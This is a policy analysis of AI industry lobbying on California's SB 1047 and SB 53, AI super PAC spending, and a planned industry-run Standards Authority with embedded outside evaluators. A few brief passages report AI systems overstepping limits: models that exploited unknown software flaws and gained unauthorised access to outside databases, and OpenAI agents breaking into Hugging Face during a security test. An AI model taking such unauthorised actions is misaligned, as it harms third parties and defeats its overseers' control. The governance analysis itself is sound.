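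TechNet's usual allies include the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and BSA, which represents software companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members come from every kind of business, also lobbies on AI, as does the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group with corporate partners. According to the group's profile in the National Law Review, *Chamber of Progress*, these partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and it does not speak for any of them.

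### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, proposed SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), developers would have had to write safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer whose model caused death or serious damage could have had to pay up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence.

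The associations opposed the bill from the start. In March 2024 the Chamber of Progress (2024) told senators that it would limit competition and slow innovation. A coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. In August the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature. Eight groups complained in a letter published by NetChoice (2024) that some of the rules went further than the European Union's.

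In September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), TechNet, CCIA and 11 other groups asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto a bill. They objected to its rules for technology that nobody had built yet and for threats that "in no way appear to be imminent".

AI companies were less united. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California's AI safety bill* describes both the split and one of the joint letters. Musk, who owned the AI developer xAI, backed the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. After legislators softened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The request for a veto mentioned no disagreement among members, whereas at least one European association nearly always adds a footnote when a member dissents.

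Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed with the associations on one point, that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. But he thought there was a problem to solve, and said that California might well need its own law if Congress did not act. He gave the associations the result they wanted without adopting most of their argument, so the veto is weak evidence that their letters persuaded him.

### SB 53 and the members who disagreed

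In 2025 Wiener introduced a much lighter bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on the risks of each new model, and to tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days.

| Who | Position on the bill | Small developers |
|---|---|---|
| CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet | Opposed unless amended | The law should cover any dangerous model, whatever the size of the company |
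| Anthropic | In favour | The law rightly exempts them |
| OpenAI | Wanted firms that sign the EU's code or a federal safety agreement to count as compliant | The state should exempt them |

The first two positions come from letters that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced in September 2025. OpenAI's comes from *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter that its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to Newsom in August 2025. The two companies disagreed about the bill, but both wanted to spare small developers. TechNet, which both had joined, criticised the bill for leaving those developers out.

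The associations had a serious argument. A small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese firm DeepSeek had shown, and Newsom's expert working group had warned against deciding which companies to regulate by their size. But the associations' tone had changed. A year earlier, when a law would have covered their largest members, the same three groups had told Newsom that the threats did not appear imminent. Now that a law left out smaller rivals, they wrote of "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

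The committee listed 13 ways in which legislators had narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. They dropped the requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the strictest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. For a company at that new threshold, the maximum fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue. BSA and the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill. Newsom signed it that September.

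These amendments are better evidence of influence than the veto, because the committee attributed them to the opposition. They do not show which opponent mattered most, and some may have resulted from companies lobbying alone.

### One set of promises, two conclusions

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a leaflet for legislators, cited coalition members' support for these commitments while urging a vote against SB 1047. This is close to using self-regulation to pre-empt legislation, although the companies made the commitments before the bill existed.

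Supporters of SB 53 drew the opposite conclusion. Sen. Scott Wiener's office described the bill as a way to turn such promises into law and hold every company to them. Anthropic argued that, without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to keep up with competitors. Developers that skipped the tests would free-ride on the public trust that careful ones earned.

The safety frameworks and the letters against SB 1047 also describe the risk differently.

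| Part of the framing | Companies' safety frameworks | Associations' letters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Severe harm from weapons, cyberattacks or models acting on their own | Lost innovation, investment and tax revenue, and other countries taking the lead |
| Measure | Whether a model's abilities reach a threshold | Compliance costs, and how many leading AI companies stay in California |
| Standard of proof | A test of what the model can do | A threat that looks imminent |
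| Responsibility | The developer | Whoever misuses the model, with rules from the federal government |

The lobbying groups and safety bodies differ most on responsibility. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the Forum's six members were among the companies that promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Four months later, associations that some of these companies supported were warning Newsom about holding developers liable for what others did with their models.

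A company can consistently hold both views. It might think the danger justifies voluntary tests but that legislators do not yet know enough to write good rules. The letters also opened with an acknowledgement that efforts to regulate AI for safety were critical, and their complaint that SB 1047 defined models by computing power and cost instead of ability fits the frameworks well. But the two accounts conflict over evidence. A framework is useful because it has a company prepare for abilities its models do not have yet, whereas the letters cited the absence of those abilities as a reason to wait.

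Some of that evidence has since appeared. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), notes that AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The associations' claim that the threats were not imminent now looks wrong for cyberattacks. No AI model has yet helped to cause the mass deaths that both bills were mainly written to prevent.

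### What the rules would cost

The associations' best argument about small companies was that SB 1047 might deprive them of the models they build on. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator gathered more than 140 technology companies to oppose the bill. Few start-ups spend $100 million on training, so the bill would seldom have applied to them directly. But many adapt models that larger developers release openly, and those developers might stop releasing models if they were liable for whatever an adapted model did.

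The California Chamber of Commerce compared a developer to an engine designer who must guarantee that nobody will ever put the engine in a dangerous car. This overstated the bill's standard, which was "reasonable care", a phrase the letter quoted. A court would not normally expect a careful designer to prevent every misuse. Still, nobody knew how a court would apply the standard to AI, and the uncertainty alone might have discouraged open releases.

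Fixed costs also take a larger share of small firms' revenue. Paperwork that costs $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue and 20% at one with $10 million. SB 53 addresses this by placing most of its duties on larger firms.

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is harder to assess. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. A company can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours, so the different deadlines add little burden. Contradictory rules would be a greater burden, for instance if one state required companies to disclose details that another required them to keep secret. So far, states have tended to copy one another. Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New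 York and Illinois, which makes the patchwork smaller than the associations predicted, although other states may still pass different rules.

### The fight over federal pre-emption

The industry prefers federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides the patchwork of state laws. The Next Web (2026) describes AI companies and their backers as remarkably consistent in demanding a single national framework.

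In 2025 Congress considered a multi-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations*, apparently compiled for this measure, includes Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and two technology trade associations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

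TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce then backed Senator Ted Cruz's AI framework and his SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules. Meta and Microsoft also appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon do not, although all four have ties to TechNet. A company may be missing from the list for many reasons, but a senator could not have learned from TechNet's support what those four wanted.

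The dissenters are closer to the associations on federal versus state regulation than the dispute over SB 53 suggests. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic also called federal rules preferable to "a patchwork of state regulations", but it disagreed with the associations about whether California should wait for federal rules.

### Two networks of super PACs

The same disagreement reached the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks did most of the AI-related spending.

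| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A federal framework that overrides stricter state laws | Stronger regulation and safeguards |
| Largest known backers | Andreessen Horowitz's founders, $50 million; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million, which it barred from use on elections |
| Raised | $80.8 million | More than $80 million by June 2026, by its own account |
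| Spent on campaigns | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

Most of these figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and the site's page on that group's rival. Public First's own total comes from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) and covers a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. The companies' staff did not all follow their bosses. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to the side that wants stricter rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Meta separately funded super PACs in Texas and California.

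The networks took opposite sides on Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him. Fortune (2026) reports that super PACs in favour of safety rules spent $19 million to support him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who told both companies behind the spending that he would not take cues from either.

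After that the networks became cautious. A week before the November election, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts attributed this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Leading the Future spent $5.2 million, its largest outlay on a general election race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) calculated that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. The spending may still have had an effect, since a legislator who wants to avoid an $8 million campaign may drop a bill before anyone notices.

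### Does the industry's wording spread?

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for information capture, in which an industry gains control of decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else. The study collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It used language models to extract the sources each comment cited and sorted commenters into six types, including companies and trade associations.

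They found little sign in the comments alone that companies overwhelm regulators with studies. In comments of equal length, businesses offered less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. But companies also meet officials privately, and they know things about their models that no one could cite.

The study counts citations, not shared wording, so it does not test whether an association's phrases spread among its members. The researchers also removed exact and near-duplicate comments because earlier work had found that mass campaigns have little effect on rules. That was sensible for their purpose, but it would also have removed comments from the companies that copied an association's text most closely. No study seems to have compared associations' letters on AI with their members' own letters phrase by phrase.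 "Patchwork" appears in many of these letters, but it is weak evidence of a shared source because the word is common in American arguments about state law.

### How far this resembles tobacco

Tobacco lobbyists could cite research from the industry's separate science body, and AI trade associations get a similar benefit from citing their members' voluntary commitments. The lobbying is much better funded than the Frontier Model Forum. Leading the Future spent more than twelve times the Forum's 2025 revenue on campaigns.

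Unlike the tobacco companies, which kept their real views in their files, AI developers publish their warnings, so a legislator can compare a company's framework with its association's letter. California has made disclosure compulsory. Newsom's working group cited the tobacco companies' concealment as a reason for openness about internal risk assessments, although SB 53 lets developers report confidentially to the state on models they use internally.

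Leading AI companies also disagree in public, whereas the cigarette makers had agreed to keep to one public position. Some ask for rules, but their sincerity is hard to judge when the rules would be easy for them to follow. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices it already followed, so the law would constrain careless rivals more than Anthropic. Oil companies similarly wanted methane limits they could meet cheaply. Anthropic's cautious support for SB 1047, a stricter bill, is somewhat better evidence of sincerity.

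A company that disagrees with its trade association can still benefit from membership. In March 2026, six months after opposing the bill that Anthropic supported, TechNet and CCIA (2026) joined two other associations in writing to the White House in support of Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. They warned of the consequences of labelling any American company a supply chain risk.

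## Would a self-regulator run by AI companies work?

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. He wrote that the funding should "likely mostly come from industry", because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a lot of computing power. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was developing the idea with Anthropic and Google. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, the three companies were already talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on developers to coordinate their testing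 and auditing.

### How the government dropped out

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House considered a joint public and private regulator, and officials drafted an executive order, but Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. A Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public objections from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be right, since officials may have listened to the two chief executives. Nvidia sells chips to most AI developers, so a regulator that slowed them could cost it sales.

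The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI has confirmed the collaboration, but the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan.

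### What the Standards Authority would do

According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises.

That last task could do the most to spread a common risk framing. The three founders' safety frameworks set quite different thresholds for cyberattacks, for example. To write one rule, the companies would have to agree on which abilities are dangerous and what evidence proves a model has them. Certified auditors would then apply those definitions at every company they examined, including companies that didn't help write them. The Frontier Model Forum's members, by contrast, are free to ignore its guidance.

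The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up with new models and want to supplement its tests, but nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

The group has also not decided who would belong to the authority. The authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. It would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt, until their models become capable enough to need assessment. The companies have not explained how the authority would enforce its rules.

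The group discussed well-known figures for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, but had not yet approached everyone on its list. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, whose organisation, METR, already evaluates models for Anthropic and OpenAI. If appointed, Barnes would be helping to write the standard that METR has to meet.

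### Promises in Washington and Scotland

While the three companies planned their authority, the White House asked a larger group of companies for promises. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Two of these companies have chief executives who had objected to a regulator. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

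The six companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, as well as outside audits and an independent board committee to review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the free-market Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves open other questions about governing frontier AI.

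The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with a government task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | A safety monitoring team of its own |
| End of 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| End of 2026 | A public timetable for adding technical safety controls |
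| End of January 2027 | Minimum standards, set by the company, for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | A compliance review by independent board members, as an aim only |

Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before an auditor had examined a single model. The chemical industry's code had a similar weakness, because it measured practices rather than pollution. Another problem is that the companies will probably hire their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify them.

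Another set of promises came from Britain. King Charles invited AI companies and others to Dumfries House in Scotland, and about two months of negotiation followed, leading to ten principles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the companies that signed them. The Ditchley Foundation, which holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. Constantin (2026) reports in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that some of the companies helped.

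The Dumfries House Principles commit signers to a "human-centred approach" to AI. Almost any developer could accept that without changing its plans, so signing is weak evidence of how careful a company is. But Responsible Care's codes also developed from a one-page statement of good intentions.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord requires by letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access much like its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station at large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. They publish independently,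 though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The history of nuclear power suggests that a self-regulator would do well to place evaluators alongside AI companies' staff. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, engineers who worked beside the operators reported them for sleeping on the job, which visiting inspectors had missed. An evaluator who sits with an AI company's staff may hear worries that a visitor would never hear. In one recent case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI code, during a security test. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored its employees' security concerns months earlier.

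The engineers at Peach Bottom could report to an agency that had the power to shut down the plant. Bank examiners also work for an agency with power over the bank. METR's staff can publish what they find at Anthropic, but they cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

More than 100 researchers and others set out terms for such arrangements in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (18 September 2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings. They also want several evaluation organisations at each company and openness about the access each one gets. OpenAI does better on the number of organisations, because Anthropic gives METR more access than its other evaluators. But OpenAI's four evaluators each work within an agreed scope, so they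 may not check one another's conclusions. Anthropic does better on publication, because it describes only a narrow power to redact.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who chooses the auditors. Suppose three competent auditors have different chances of objecting to the release of the same borderline model: 10%, 30% and 50%. A company that chooses its own auditor can hire the most lenient and face only a 10% chance of an objection. If the Standards Authority assigned auditors at random, the chance would be 30%. It would also be 30% if the authority certified only the two stricter auditors and let the company choose. Certification can therefore do as much good as random assignment, but only if the authority refuses to certify auditors who are too lenient, even though its founders would be the auditors' customers.

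### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who drafts them, who has a say and "whose interests the rules are protecting", The Straits Times reports.

The reported plan partly supports this criticism. Three competitors would decide what counts as a frontier model, write the tests for such models and certify the people who check the results. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority could become a barrier to entry, particularly for developers of open models.

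The founders can reasonably reply that the authority would mostly burden its own members in its early years, while Meta and smaller developers saved the cost of testing. Companies do not usually form a cartel to raise only their own costs. Writing useful tests also requires people who have built such models, and many of them work for the founders.

But the exemption may end. If an open model reaches the threshold in 2028, its developer will have to follow rules that closed developers wrote two years earlier. If one of those rules required a company to withdraw a model within a day of a serious incident, Anthropic could comply by switching the model off, but the developer of an open model could not, because thousands of people would already have copies. Such a rule would make open releases impossible even if nobody intended to harm competitors.

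The founders could answer much of the objection by giving open-model developers seats while the rules are still being drafted, much as the Canadian chemical makers consulted their panel of outsiders. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has also offered help. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute does not want to impose requirements.

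In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this "regulatory capture". The leading developers therefore face accusations of forming a cartel if they regulate themselves and of regulatory capture if they ask the government to regulate them.

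History partly supports Sacks's charge, since the large banks involved early in the Basel rules won important concessions. But those banks lobbied for lower capital requirements, while a power to block training would fall first on the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. The charge would be stronger if the law also placed heavy duties on companies far behind them.

Other critics think companies should not police themselves at all. Stan reports that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger.

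Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are complex and that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into" them. Evaluators now work at Anthropic and OpenAI, which weakens that argument. A better defence is that Congress is at an impasse, so without a private regulator there would probably be none in 2027.

Whether that defence holds depends partly on how the authority affects the chance of a law. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum warned that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation to answer public worries. In that case, the code would pre-empt a law, as the tobacco companies hoped their advertising codes would. But the White House asked the companies to agree on standards before it acted, so a working set of rules might make a law easier to write.

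### How the plan compares with earlier bodies

INPO (the nuclear industry's institute) and FINRA suggested five conditions for effective self-regulation. FINRA's record also suggests a sixth condition, that members cannot easily leave.

| Condition | What the companies have planned | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside threat | No agency would supervise the authority, though states and courts may act | Partly |
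| Impartial checks | Outsiders would test models, but nobody has said who would choose them | Partly |
| Sanctions | None announced | No |
| Few firms | Three founders | Yes |
| Members cannot easily leave | No law would require a company to join | No |
| A forum for revising rules | The founders would have one, but other developers might not | Partly |

Under this design, the authority could probably write good standards and improve the quality of audits, but it would be unlikely to stop a company that had decided to break the rules.

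Fines on FINRA's scale would not deter a large AI developer from releasing a model before outside tests are finished. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a month and could earn 2% more, or $100 million, by releasing a model a month early. If the self-regulator has a 50% chance of proving the violation, the fine must exceed $200 million to make the early release unprofitable. FINRA collected less than $100 million in fines from all its members in 2024.

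Expulsion would also be a weaker threat than it is for brokers. A broker whom FINRA expels loses its business, but an AI company could leave the authority and go on selling the same model. Expulsion would hurt the company only if others cared about its membership. An insurer gave INPO's grades much of their force, and suppliers did the same for the chemical distributors' audits. Hospitals, banks or insurers could give the authority similar power if each decided for itself to buy only from members. If the founders organised such a boycott, they would risk an antitrust suit.

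Having few members makes it easier for each to notice what the others do, but it also limits how much safer the authority can make the industry. Suppose six developers each have an independent 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident. The chance that at least one does so is about 5.9%. If the authority halves the risk at its three founders and changes nothing elsewhere, the chance falls to 4.4%. If it halved the risk at all six, the chance would fall to 3.0%. An accident at any of the other three would probably also hurt the founders, because all six share a reputation.

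The three founders also compete much more directly than the nuclear utilities did, so they would have good reason not to lend engineers to inspect one another's unreleased models. The authority could employ its own examiners, as FINRA does, but it would need a far larger budget than the Frontier Model Forum's. Hassabis seems to expect this, since he mentioned substantial funding.

The threat from government is real but scattered. In June, Trump created a 30-day federal review of new models, but it is voluntary and cannot block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The federal task force has taken a harder tone. It told developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

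Stronger pressure may come from the states and the courts. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that California has proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that Representative Lori Trahan has updated the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set minimum national rules. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits can make a company more careful, but people usually can't sue until somebody has been harmed.

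Congress could supply most of what the plan lacks by requiring frontier developers to join the authority and letting a federal agency approve its rules and review its penalties. That is roughly how FINRA works, and it is close to what the three companies wanted before the draft order failed. A developer could no longer escape a penalty by resigning, and a competitor such as Cohere could appeal to the agency instead of to its rivals. The authority would still not be impartial, because its members would pay for it.
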